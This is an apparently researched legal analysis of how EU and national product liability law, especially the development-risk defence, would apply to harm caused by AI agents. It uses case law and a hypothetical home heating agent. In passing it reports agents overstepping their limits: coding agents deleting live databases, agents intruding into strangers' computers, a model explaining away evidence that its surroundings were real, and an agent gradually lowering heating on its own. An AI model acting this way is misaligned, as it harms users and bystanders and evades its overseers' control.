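An earlier decision by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (1995), supported Burton's conclusion. In June 1990 a nine-year-old girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when one of the bottles exploded. It had a hairline crack that the bottler had missed despite seven inspections using the latest technology. The court held that consumers expect bottles to have no cracks, even microscopic ones, whether or not anyone can find them. The defence failed because the danger of reusable bottles of fizzy water was well known.

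The court also reasoned more broadly that the defence applies only to design defects, not manufacturing defects, according to the headnote in HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), a bulletin for German accident insurers. If the court meant this literally, Burton disagreed, because a manufacturing problem can also be unknown when it first appears.

An Amsterdam court reached the opposite result on the defence in February 1999. A patient had received blood containing HIV during heart surgery. BIICL's *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a summary by a British institute of comparative law, explains that the donor had probably caught the virus too recently for any test to detect it. The blood bank put the chance of such an infection at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect it to be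 entirely free of HIV. But it found the blood bank not liable under the development-risk defence, since a newer test was not yet practical for screening.

The blood bank knew of the risk, since it had estimated it. On Burton's reading, the defence should have failed because it does not cover known risks. He noted that it was unclear from the Dutch judgment whether anyone had argued this. The Dutch court also asked what could have been expected of the blood bank, which has more to do with whether a product is defective than with what science could discover.

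In 2000, an Australian court likewise excused a seller of oysters that carried hepatitis A, although it was common knowledge that oysters could carry hepatitis. The case is weak evidence of what the European wording means, because the Australian statute refers more clearly to the defect in the goods that caused the loss.

The German and English reading is more convincing than the Dutch one. It seems harsh to make a blood bank pay when it could have done nothing more, but the same is true of every case of strict liability in which the producer took care. The Dutch approach would also give the most protection to producers whose products fail rarely and at random. The victims of such failures are the least able to prove negligence and so most need strict liability.

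### Two cases about artificial hips

Later English judges criticised a different part of Burton's judgment, his approach to deciding whether a product is defective. In *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (2016), Mr Justice Hickinbottom of the High Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim against the manufacturer of his artificial hip, part of which had broken. Crown Office Chambers, the barristers' chambers that had represented the manufacturer, wrote in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) that the ruling "revisits and departs from" Burton's. Burton had sorted products into standard and non-standard ones, but Hickinbottom did not think judges needed to do this. He also allowed them to consider how easily a producer could have avoided a risk and what benefits the product brought.

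This gives judges more freedom but makes the outcome harder to predict. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability*, a 2017 note in the Cambridge Law Journal, criticizes *Wilkes* for rejecting much of Burton's framework while giving little guidance to replace it.

Mrs Justice Andrews took the same flexible approach in the High Court case *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), where 312 claimants sued over artificial hips. The hips' metal parts rubbed together and released fine debris, and some patients reacted badly to it. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the hip's inherent tendency to shed metal in normal use was not itself a defect. The claimants had to show that the hip was abnormally risky by the standards of 2002, when it came onto the market. Mondaq's *England Wales High Court judgment in metal on metal hip group litigation* reports that they could not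 prove it was materially more likely to fail within ten years than a comparable hip.

Neither case ruled on the development-risk defence, so Burton's distinction between known and unknown risks survived. But the hip cases make courts less likely to reach that defence. If a judge can consider how hard a risk was to avoid when deciding whether a product was defective, the producer may win on that point and never need the defence.

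### New Jersey changes its mind

American courts have faced the same problem in claims that a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos companies, which replied that science could not have discovered the danger when they sold the product. The court did not allow this defence and treated the companies as if they had known about the danger. According to ELR's summary, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp*, it did so partly because manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries among their customers, and because a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades ago would confuse the jury.

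Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court limited the duty to warn to dangers that the manufacturer knew or could reasonably have known about, and confined *Beshada* to its own facts. The case was *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), in which the claimant said an antibiotic she took as a child had discoloured her teeth. According to a history published by the New Jersey Courts, people had come to see *Beshada* as going too far. It is hard to find a principled reason for treating asbestos differently from other products, but the exception has lasted. The court restated *Beshada* in an asbestos case as recently as 2020.

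*Feldman* still differs from ordinary negligence because the manufacturer must prove that the information was unavailable. But its standard is easier to meet than the European one. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40C*, a model jury instruction, refers to reliable information "generally available or reasonably obtainable" in the industry, while the European Court of Justice expressly refused to limit the relevant knowledge to one industry.

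A developer can always warn that its AI agent may do unexpected things, as the fictional Company Y did in Singapore's booking example, but such a general warning does not tell users which precautions to take. *Feldman* concerns dangers specific enough to name. By mid-2026, for example, a developer of coding agents could have warned that they might delete live databases. No developer could have warned of a danger that nobody had yet imagined, which is why *Beshada* looked more like a way of making manufacturers insure their customers than a duty to warn.

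### What the defect in an agent is

The European decisions matter for agents because the EU's revised Directive keeps a version of the defence. If an agent fills a gap in its instructions badly and injures someone, the producer will have reason to describe the defect as narrowly as possible.

The injured person would describe the defect as the agent's general tendency to guess at what it has not been told and act on bad guesses. Researchers had measured this tendency and published the results well before most of the incidents of 2026. A developer who says it could not have known which task would go wrong is in the same position as the blood authorities, who could not have known which bag was infected. It also does not help the developer that nobody can explain why the model made a particular choice, since Burton treated hepatitis as a risk that was known before anyone had identified the virus.

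A 2013 ruling by Germany's Bundesgerichtshof, quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells (2013), also supports this argument. The court held that the defence concerns the general risk of a fault that comes with the chosen design, not the specific fault in the product that did the damage. An agent allowed to use powerful tools without asking carries an obvious risk of that kind.

The developer would reply that "fills gaps badly" could describe almost any mistake by an agent or a human assistant. If that were the defect, it was known before anyone sold the first agent, and the defence could never apply to this technology, although lawmakers kept it to protect innovation. The blood authorities knew about a particular illness. If knowing that blood can carry disease had been enough, HIV would also have been a known risk when the first patients caught it from transfusions, and the defence could never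 cover a new virus.

On this view, the defect is a particular pattern of behaviour, such as Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real, which Anthropic described in September 2026. If a similar tendency had caused an ordinary agent to injure someone a year earlier, the developer could have argued that general studies of vague instructions would not have led anyone to discover it.

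Both descriptions can be pushed too far, and the hepatitis case suggests a level of detail between them. Scientists knew what the infection did to patients, how it reached them and roughly how common it was, but not its cause or which bags of blood contained it. A court could ask whether accessible research had identified the type of act, the type of harm and roughly how often it happened. By April 2026 this was true of coding agents that delete data after a bad guess. It was probably not yet true of agents that break into a stranger's computer because they mistake it for part of an exercise. The defence might defeat claims by the first victims of that behaviour, but it would not defeat claims by people injured by products released after the July disclosures.

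### What developers could have found out

Tesauro's view that one isolated scientist's warning can defeat the defence could cause trouble for AI developers. Researchers and commentators have predicted so many failures of AI agents that somebody has probably suggested almost any accident in advance. If every such prediction defeated the defence, developers could almost never rely on it. A more sensible reading of Article 7(e) is that the prediction must be specific enough to lead a competent tester to the defect, since the defence depends on whether existing knowledge made discovery possible.

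It is also uncertain which sources such knowledge may come from. For example, the complaint that preceded the PocketOS deletion was on a support forum, which is hardly scientific literature. But anybody could have found it with a search engine, unlike research in the Manchurian journal that Tesauro used as an example.

Companies hold the knowledge that is hardest to reach today. Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of Manchuria might be unpublished research kept in one company's laboratory. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only by searching its own test records, which no rival could search. Until Anthropic disclosed the intrusions, another developer could fairly have called knowledge of them inaccessible.

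It would be perverse if Anthropic could have said the same about its own records. The European Court of Justice's test depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what the individual producer knew. Read literally, that test could protect a company that discovered a defect and kept it secret. Burton's version avoids this because it covers a defect that "is known or should have been known". A court would probably prefer his version, since the literal reading would give developers a reason not to publish what they learn.

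### Where the comparison with blood fails

Burton called an infected bag of blood a non-standard product, meaning one that departs from what the producer intended and is less safe as a result. The authorities had argued that all blood was equally defective because all of it carried the risk. Burton rejected this as "a very philosophical approach", since 99 bags in 100 would never hurt anyone.

The philosophical approach is accurate for an AI model. Every copy of a version contains the same numbers, so any copy could make the same mistake in the same circumstances. Unlike a patient who receives a clean bag of blood, a user whose agent has handled 9,999 requests well is still at risk on the next one. An agent that deletes a database is therefore a standard product in Burton's terms, rather than a faulty copy, and its safety depends on its design.

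Because of this difference, the developer cannot use the argument that worked for the Dutch blood bank. It cannot say that it was unable to pick out a defective copy from sound ones, because a defect in the design is in every copy from the day of release. The developer could have studied any copy for as long as it liked. The blood service had no reliable test for hepatitis C in 1988, but a developer can run its agent through many simulated jobs, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

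The developer could argue that testers find only what they think of trying. An agent may behave well in every simulation and then fail when a user's wording, an unusual file and a broken service coincide. This argument is better than the one the blood authorities had, because the danger may be unknown, not just hard to locate. It also fits the German view that the defence exists for design defects. But the developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the weakness with existing methods, which will be difficult if the failure is easy to reproduce afterwards.

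The same difference makes it harder to prove a defect in the first place. Comparing an infected bag with a clean one shows what is wrong with it. An agent that guesses wrongly once in a thousand times is behaving as its developer built it, just as the artificial hips in *Gee* shed metal because metal parts rub together. A claimant might have to show that the agent failed materially more often than its competitors. If they all fail at about the same rate, that comparison will not help, although Burton would still have asked what the public was entitled to expect.

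Evidence that experts knew of a danger defeats the development-risk defence, but if the public also knew of it and accepted it, the agent may not be defective. Burton held that only the public's knowledge, not doctors', could lower the standard of safety. An injured person is therefore in the best position when researchers have described a failure in detail but the public has not heard of it. That was true of hepatitis C in 1988 and is still true of many failures of AI agents, but it will become less so as newspapers report them. Even then, people who know that agents make mistakes have not necessarily accepted that a neighbour's agent may injure them.

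In the heating example, the neighbour has to find a defect in the agent, and the hidden pipe does not count because it is part of the building. The pipe does resemble the infected bag in that everyone knows pipes in empty flats can freeze, but nobody could have known about this one. Frost protection is a sensible setting, so the most promising candidate for a defect is the lack of a reminder to turn off the water before a long absence. If a court accepts that, the developer cannot use the defence even on the Dutch reading, because the reminder was missing from every copy and anyone who looked could have noticed. Otherwise, the neighbour loses before the defence comes up.

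## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applied to an AI agent

When the EU revised its product liability law in 2024, it kept the development-risk defence but extended the period over which courts judge what science could have discovered. Before considering that defence, a court would ask whether the agent is a product, whether the Directive covers the claimant's loss, whether the agent was defective and which companies could be liable.

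The neighbour in the heating example would sue under national law, because a directive binds member states, which must then pass their own laws to implement it. They have until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws, which may not give injured people more or less protection than the Directive does, except where it expressly allows a difference.

### Agents released after 8 December 2026

As first published, the Directive applied to products released after 9 December 2026 and the 1985 directive to products released before that day, so neither covered a product released on 9 December. (A company releases a product when it first places it on the EU market or, failing that, first puts it into service there.) The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the new Directive's date to 8 December.

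Which directive applies depends on when the product was released, not on when the accident happened. If a developer released a home agent in November 2026 and it floods a flat in 2028, the 1985 directive still applies, unless the agent has changed substantially in the meantime. Under recital 40 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), if an update or an AI system's own continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as released on the day of the change. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a directive's articles, in which the lawmakers give their reasons.

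Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4 counts a change to a product as a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. An update that let a temperature-monitoring agent control the boiler would probably meet both. Swapping the agent's model for a newer one might not, because the developer can say in its first risk assessment that it expects to do this.

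In the heating example, suppose the developer released the agent on 15 December 2026 and the pipe burst the following month. The agent is clearly a product, because Article 4 includes software in the definition, and under recital 13 it doesn't matter whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Information is not a product, but the developer could hardly argue that it had supplied only information, since the agent turned down the heating itself. The developer of an app that only advised the owner to choose frost protection might make that argument.

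The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who wrote a program like OpenClaw might therefore not be liable for its defects, but a company that built the program into a home agent and sold the agent would be. Giving the agent away would not necessarily exempt the company, because recital 14 treats supplying software in exchange for personal data as commercial if the company uses the data for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

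### Which of the losses count

Under Article 6 of the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have this right. However, an insurer that has already paid for someone's damaged furniture could take over that part of the claim.

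| Loss in the heating example | Amount | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's broken wrist | €12,000 | Yes | Personal injury |
| Neighbour's furniture | €8,000 | Yes | Damage to property |
| Neighbour's private data | €1,000 | Yes | Destruction of data without professional use |
| Neighbour's client files | €5,000 | No | Professional data |
| Shop's lost trade | €6,000 | No | Pure economic loss, suffered by a company |

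If the neighbour can show a defect, the Directive covers €21,000 of the €32,000. It sets no minimum claim, and Article 15 prevents contracts and national laws from capping the sum.

The Directive covers property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes any data the owner uses for work, even partly. The lawmakers explain in recital 22 that they wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. If the neighbour used one laptop for family photographs and client files, the Directive would cover the laptop and the photographs but not the client files. It would also exclude an address book that listed both friends and clients.

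The shop's claim fails both because a company runs the shop and because the lost trade is pure economic loss. A shopkeeper trading without a company would still fail for the second reason. Even if the water had damaged that shopkeeper's stock, the damage would not be covered, because the stock is property used exclusively for work. Lost income counts when it results from a covered injury, so the neighbour's €12,000 could include wages lost while the wrist healed.

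These limits would exclude most of the harm that agents caused in 2026, even if all of it had happened in Europe under the new rules. PocketOS and the car rental firms are businesses, so they could not claim. William Baude used his lecture notes for work, and he got them back from Dropbox. Under Recital 20, a person who can retrieve data at no cost may have suffered no material loss. In Singapore's booking example, the cloud company's customers had their documents exposed, not destroyed, and the thieves took their money. Recital 24 excludes privacy infringements and pure economic loss as grounds for a claim, so these customers would have to rely on data protection law or negligence.

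The neighbour can also sue in negligence for the client files, because Article 2 leaves other national claims untouched. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. As *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes it, a court would have presumed causation if the claimant showed that the defendant broke a particular law, that its negligence probably influenced the AI's output and that the output led to the damage. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The neighbour would therefore have to prove carelessness under ordinary national rules.

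### Money lost through an agent

The gap in coverage for pure economic loss is larger for agents than for most products, because people increasingly let agents handle their money. On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *"You don't want rogue agents"*). Under the bank's rules, agents that do reach its systems must identify themselves as AI agents, label all their traffic and truthfully answer any question about whether they are human.

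JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make customers who use an agent responsible for errors that result from its "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions", for its unintended actions, and for actions that exceed the authority they gave it. If an agent interpreted an instruction sensibly but the result was bad, that would probably count as an unintended action. The clause therefore covers disobedience, misunderstanding and gap-filling, and is harsher on customers than agency law is on principals.

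Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November also make customers responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) describes similar warnings from two more American banks.

New York law governs JPMorgan's clause, and the bank states elsewhere in its terms that they do not reduce its obligations to clients under applicable law, so a customer may still have rights under banking or consumer legislation. The clause also applies only between the customer and the bank, so the customer could try to recover the money from the agent's developer.

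The Directive would not help with that. Suppose a customer in Spain, whose bank has adopted the same terms, tells an agent to "put my spare cash where it earns more". The agent moves €10,000 to an investment firm that soon collapses, and the money is lost. The customer's claim under the Directive fails because nobody is injured, no object is damaged and no data is lost. The court never considers whether the agent was defective. The claim would fail even if the bank had built the agent, as Colliander says several large American banks are doing. Article 15 forbids companies from excluding their liability by contract, but this covers only liability under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also connects JPMorgan's warning to the European rules, under which a company that sells agents will be liable for injuries and destroyed personal data but not for customers' lost money.

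### Whether a sensible choice can come from a defective product

To recover the €21,000, the neighbour must first prove a defect. The developer would argue that the agent chose the setting a careful house-sitter would have chosen. An ordinary thermostat set to frost protection would have let the same pipe freeze, and nobody would call that thermostat defective.

This is a good argument, but part of it addresses the test for negligence, which is whether somebody behaved reasonably. Article 7 concerns the safety people are entitled to expect. A product can work exactly as its maker intended and still fall short because its design is unsafe. Recital 30 refers to the expectations of the public at large, which includes people who never chose to use an agent, such as the downstairs neighbour of someone who did.

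Article 7 also requires courts to consider the product's presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use, both of which help the neighbour. People normally give home agents vague instructions, so this use is foreseeable, and a developer that advertises an agent as able to look after an empty home has led people to expect that it can do so in winter. An inconspicuous warning in the manual would not protect the developer, because under recital 31 a company cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product".

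But none of this makes frost protection an unsafe setting. When an agent has made a sensible choice, any defect is more likely to be a missing safeguard, which here would be the reminder to turn off the water. A reminder that appears while the owner is packing can change what the owner does, unlike a list of dangers that the owner accepted months earlier. This matters because the developer might object that a reminder is only a warning, and that warnings do not make a defective product safe. An agent that could close the water valve itself would be safer still.

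If rival agents already gave such reminders, Article 7(3) would bar a court from finding this one defective solely because a better product exists. The court could still treat the rivals' practice as evidence of what the public expects. The Directive is less clear about a safeguard that no company has yet adopted. Article 7 requires courts to consider "all circumstances" but doesn't mention the cost or difficulty of a precaution, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between the English judges in the hepatitis and hip cases.

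A defect would be easier to show if the agent had lowered the heating below the frost-protection setting. Suppose it reconsiders "keep the bills down" every few days and, with the owner still away and silent, lowers the setting slightly each time until even well-insulated pipes freeze. The owner never forbade any of these steps, but the public is surely entitled to expect that an agent in charge of heating will not let an empty flat freeze. This case also raises the question of what the agent's developer could have discovered.

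### Who answers for the defect

Article 8 of the Directive places liability on manufacturers and, in some cases, on the businesses that import or distribute their products. It does not list users, so the neighbour can sue the agent's owner only under national law, unless the owner has altered the agent and supplied it to others in the course of business.

If a German company builds the agent on an American company's model and sells the agent under its own name, the German company is the manufacturer of the product and the American company is the manufacturer of a component. The American company is also liable if its component made the product defective. In that case, the neighbour can claim the full €21,000 from either company, but only once, and the companies must divide the cost between themselves. If an American company sells a finished agent directly in Europe, the importer or the company's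 authorised representative in the EU may also be liable.

Who could be liable differs between the two versions of the flood. The missing reminder is a flaw in the design of the finished agent. Under Article 11(1)(f), the model's developer is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer, so the German company would probably pay alone. If the drift comes from the model reinterpreting old instructions, both companies could be liable. The German company could not defend itself by saying it had bought the model, because it is liable for defective components that it integrated into its product.

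The thermostat's manufacturer might be a third defendant. Recital 17 treats a digital service as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and gives the example of a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. But the service must be within the manufacturer's control, and under recital 18 a manufacturer does not take control merely by making a connection technically possible. A manufacturer that lets any agent connect to its thermostat therefore probably does not control this one. It would be different if the manufacturer had sold the agent as part of the thermostat.

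A deployer that substantially modifies an agent and then supplies it to others can be liable as its manufacturer. This would probably apply to a letting company that removed the agent's lower temperature limit and supplied the altered version to its tenants. A deployer does not become a manufacturer by giving the agent a vague request, because that is only use of the product.

### What the neighbour has to prove

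Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The neighbour doesn't have the agent's records but can request them under Article 9. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. According to recital 42, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. The neighbour could ask for the temperature settings the agent chose that month, the developer's tests in empty homes and any complaints about earlier floods.

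The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer refuses to disclose evidence. It also does so if the claimant shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. Letting a flat freeze in January might qualify if a heating agent did it, but choosing frost protection would not, because that choice looks reasonable.

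Article 10(4) provides another presumption for technically complex cases. It applies if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or that it caused the damage, and shows that whichever they cannot prove is at least likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings. The neighbour could use this presumption in the case of the drifting agent. They would have to show that the agent probably had a dangerous tendency, but not explain why the model kept revising its decision.

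This presumption is less useful against the agent that chose frost protection, because everyone can see what it did and that it gave no reminder. The dispute is over how much safety the public may expect, which a presumption about hidden facts cannot settle. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts that proving a defect in complex, adaptive systems will raise questions of interpretation. With gap-filling acts, the legal standard may be uncertain even when the facts are clear.

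If the court accepts the missing reminder as a defect, causation is easier for the neighbour to establish. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation where the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, and water damage is to be expected when nobody reminds people to turn off their water in winter. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the owner had dismissed the same reminder from another device the previous winter.

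### Unexpected behaviour and undiscoverable defects

Suppose the neighbour sues over the drifting agent. The developer relies on the development-risk defence, now in Article 11(1)(e), arguing that nobody had seen or described such behaviour when the pipe burst, a few weeks after the agent's release.

The neighbour would cite recital 32. Under that recital, a company that builds a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable if that behaviour harms someone. This seems to rule out the defence that Article 11(1)(e) gives developers.

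Article 11(2) restricts a different defence, which requires a manufacturer to show that the defect probably did not exist at the time of release. A developer cannot use that defence if the defect is due to software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within its control. It could not argue, for example, that the agent was sound in December and became dangerous only after three weeks alone. Article 11(2) does not cover defects that nobody could have discovered, so it does not resolve the conflict.

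If the recital and the article really conflict, the article prevails. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a company had received a subsidy for exporting cheese to Yugoslavia, and German customs wanted the money back because the cheese was meant for further processing. A recital suggested that the subsidy was for cheese that people would eat directly. The Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can use it to depart from a law's provisions or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

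Recitals can still guide courts to the purpose of an ambiguous provision, according to the official notes to the UK's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018), which explain how courts read EU legislation. The neighbour could therefore use recital 32 more modestly, to interpret the word "defectiveness". On this reading, the defect is the agent's general ability to behave unexpectedly. The developer knowingly designed the agent with that ability, so the defect was discoverable from the start. The defence would remain in the Directive but would almost never succeed in cases about AI agents.

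That reading probably goes too far. Lawmakers kept the defence when they revised the law with AI expressly in mind. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls it one of the pillars of product liability law and notes that the Commission's 2022 proposal already contained it. Article 18 lets member states withdraw the defence for specific categories of products, under strict conditions. They would have little reason to withdraw it for AI if recital 32 already had that effect.

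The recital is better read as explaining Article 7, which requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The recital mainly stops a developer from arguing that an agent is not defective if nobody expected its behaviour. The developer can still raise the development-risk defence afterwards.

It is also uncertain whether the recital covers every agent. An agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions, as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could, can clearly develop unexpected behaviour. The drifting agent, however, may have only a fixed model and a short list of notes. Its developer could argue that it had the same tendency on the day of release and that nobody had left it alone long enough to notice. That would weaken the neighbour's argument from recital 32, but it would also make the defence harder to prove, because a simulated month in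 an empty flat would presumably have revealed the tendency.

### How updates extend the period of knowledge

Under the 1985 directive, courts judged what science could have discovered by the time the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the revised Directive adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does. A company that runs an agent on its own servers normally keeps that ability until it closes the service.

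The word "or" makes the article ambiguous. A developer could argue that it may choose the earlier date and prove only that the defect was undiscoverable at release. Recital 52, which can help interpret the article, mentions only the period of control. This suggests that the developer must show that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period. That reading also fits the purpose of the change, since it gives a company that can still correct a product less reason to ignore new research.

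Suppose researchers publish the first study of drifting heating agents in October 2027. If the neighbour's flat flooded in January 2027, before the study appeared, the developer may have a defence, provided it can also explain why testing would not have revealed the drift. If an identical agent floods another flat in January 2028, the defence fails, even though the developer released both agents in December 2026. It would fail even if the study had appeared the day before the flood, because the test under Article 11(1)(e) is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, with no extra time allowed to write and test an update.

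Read literally, the new wording could count everything people learn from investigating an accident, provided the developer still controls the agent afterwards. The first flood would then reveal the defect, and the developer would lose the defence even against the first victim. Lawmakers can hardly have meant to keep a defence that fails whenever a developer needs it, so a court would probably count only the knowledge available when the damage occurred.

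*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a reading of the proposed directive under which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond its manufacturer's control. The definition in Article 4(5) makes this reading hard to support, because it bases control on consent to changes in the product and on the ability to update it. A developer can have both even if it cannot predict the chatbot's answers.

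The developer's control can end if an owner downloads an agent that runs on a home computer and the developer cannot send updates. Knowledge gained after that point would not count. This gives developers some reason to give up the ability to update their products, which would be bad for safety. But few are likely to do so for this reason, because they would remain liable for faults that were discoverable all along but could no longer correct them.

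### The owner's share of the blame

If the court accepts the missing reminder as a defect, the developer cannot claim that it was undiscoverable, and owes the neighbour €21,000. The owner gave a vague instruction and went away without turning off the water, but this does not reduce the neighbour's claim. Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer remains liable for all of the damage when a defect and a third party's act or omission cause it together, and the owner is a third party in relation to the neighbour.

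This rule greatly weakens the intervening-act argument. A developer cannot escape liability by showing that a careless user contributed to the harm, or even that a hacker exploited a weakness in the product (recital 55). The agent's own choice does not count as a third party's act, because the agent is the product. But Article 13(1) applies only if the defect was also a cause of the harm. If the owner had left every window open through a week of hard frost, the developer could argue that the pipe would have burst whatever reminder the agent had given. National courts would decide this under their own rules on causation.

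The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the owner, since the Directive leaves national rules on contribution in place. If a court held the owner one-third responsible, the developer would pay the neighbour the full €21,000 and could then claim €7,000 back from the owner. If the owner had no insurance and no money, the developer would bear the whole sum.

If the owner is the injured person, a court may reduce or reject the claim under Article 13(2) because of the owner's own fault. For example, the owner might slip on the frozen kitchen floor and break an ankle, at a cost of €10,000. Asking the agent to "keep the bills down" should not count as fault, because handling requests like that is what the agent is for. Recital 55's example of fault is negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. If the developer had sent an update that added the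 reminder, and the owner had ignored it for weeks, a court that put the owner's share of the blame at 40% would award €6,000. The neighbour, who could not have installed the update, would still receive the full €21,000.

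## National laws and bills on unforeseeable AI harm

The first person harmed by the heating agent that lowered the temperature step by step could go without compensation, because the developer might prove that nobody could have discovered the tendency in time. The EU lets its member states drop this development-risk defence, so in a few countries the developer would have to pay anyway. Legislators in London, Brussels and Washington are considering other changes, but most would only make it easier to sue a company that was careless or sold a defective product.

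### Countries without the development-risk defence

Under Article 18 of the Directive, a state that already makes producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep its rule, without giving reasons, if it sends the text to the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants to introduce or amend such a rule must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it by a public interest and show that it goes no further than necessary. It must also notify the Commission and then wait six months, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. The Commission has no veto under Article 18, but it could take a state to court for breaking the conditions, as it did with the United Kingdom over the 1985 directive.

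If a government notified the Commission on 15 January 2027 that it wanted to deny the defence to developers of AI agents that control heating, gas or water in homes, it might have to wait until 15 July to do so. These agents are probably a specific enough category, whereas "software" might be too broad. The government could say that it wants to protect neighbours who never chose to use an agent. Developers might reply that compulsory testing would protect neighbours at less cost. But the defence applies only to defects that no available test could reveal, so more testing would not compensate people harmed by those defects.

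Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 directive, and Finland's draft law implementing the new directive also omits it. Other countries made narrower exceptions. Spain excluded the defence for medicines and food, France excluded it for products derived from the human body, and Germany has a separate regime for licensed medicines. None of these exceptions covers a home agent. The developer of the drifting agent would therefore owe its first victim €21,000 in Finland, but might owe nothing in Spain, France or Germany. Being based in Germany would not protect a developer from the Finnish rule, because the law of the country where the injured person lives normally governs such a claim if the product was sold there.

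Applying Finland's old rule to AI agents probably does not amount to introducing a new rule, though a developer might argue that it does because the old rule was never meant for software downloaded from the internet or run in the cloud. Article 18 lets states keep their existing rules, and it describes those rules as applying even to what was undiscoverable while the product was "within the manufacturer's control", a period that the 1985 directive did not mention. The lawmakers evidently expected the old exclusions to operate within the new law, which covers software.

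Dropping the defence does not make a developer liable for every surprise, because even in Finland the neighbour must still prove a defect.

### What the defence is worth

Governments that keep the defence usually say that innovation would suffer without it. In a 2004 study for the European Commission, the Italian research foundation Fondazione Rosselli concluded that the defence helped keep insurance affordable and left companies more money for research. It also concluded that companies in risky, innovative industries would struggle to insure themselves without the defence.

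That study is 22 years old and is weak evidence of what an AI developer would pay for cover today. Finland and Luxembourg have managed without the defence for more than three decades, but they are small markets, and a company that sells across Europe can spread the cost of a few Finnish claims over all its customers. If Germany or France dropped the defence, the effect on prices could be much larger. The European Commission's review of the Directive may provide better evidence. Article 20 requires the Commission to report by 9 December 2030 on the law's costs and benefits, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

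A state could also keep the defence and compensate victims through a national scheme. Article 8(5) allows such schemes for people injured by defective products when no company can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent, and says that they should preferably not use public money. For example, a yearly charge of €1 on each of 100,000 home agents would raise €100,000, enough to pay four victims €21,000 each and leave €16,000 to run the scheme. Users would share the cost of defects that nobody could have discovered. Like the Finnish rule, such a scheme would not help the neighbour if the agent was not defective.

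### When a state misses the deadline

The deadline for implementing the Directive is also 9 December 2026. Individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a state misses the deadline, the neighbour would have to sue under the old national statute. The court would have to interpret that statute in line with the Directive as far as possible, but it could not rewrite it.

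If the old statute plainly excluded software, the claim against the developer could fail. The neighbour might then sue the state for the flood damage. The EU's highest court has held since 1991 that a government may have to compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement a directive. But the neighbour would have to show that the Directive, properly implemented, would have given them a claim, so the state would not have to pay for damage from a sensible choice by an agent that was not defective.

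### The Law Commission's proposals

The United Kingdom has left the EU and does not have to follow the new Directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 is still based on the old one and probably does not cover an AI system that is purely software. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is consulting from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 on the provisional proposals in its *Product liability*. These would define AI systems as products however a company supplies them, and would extend liability to online marketplaces and other businesses. People could also claim for destroyed data and for property they use partly for work.

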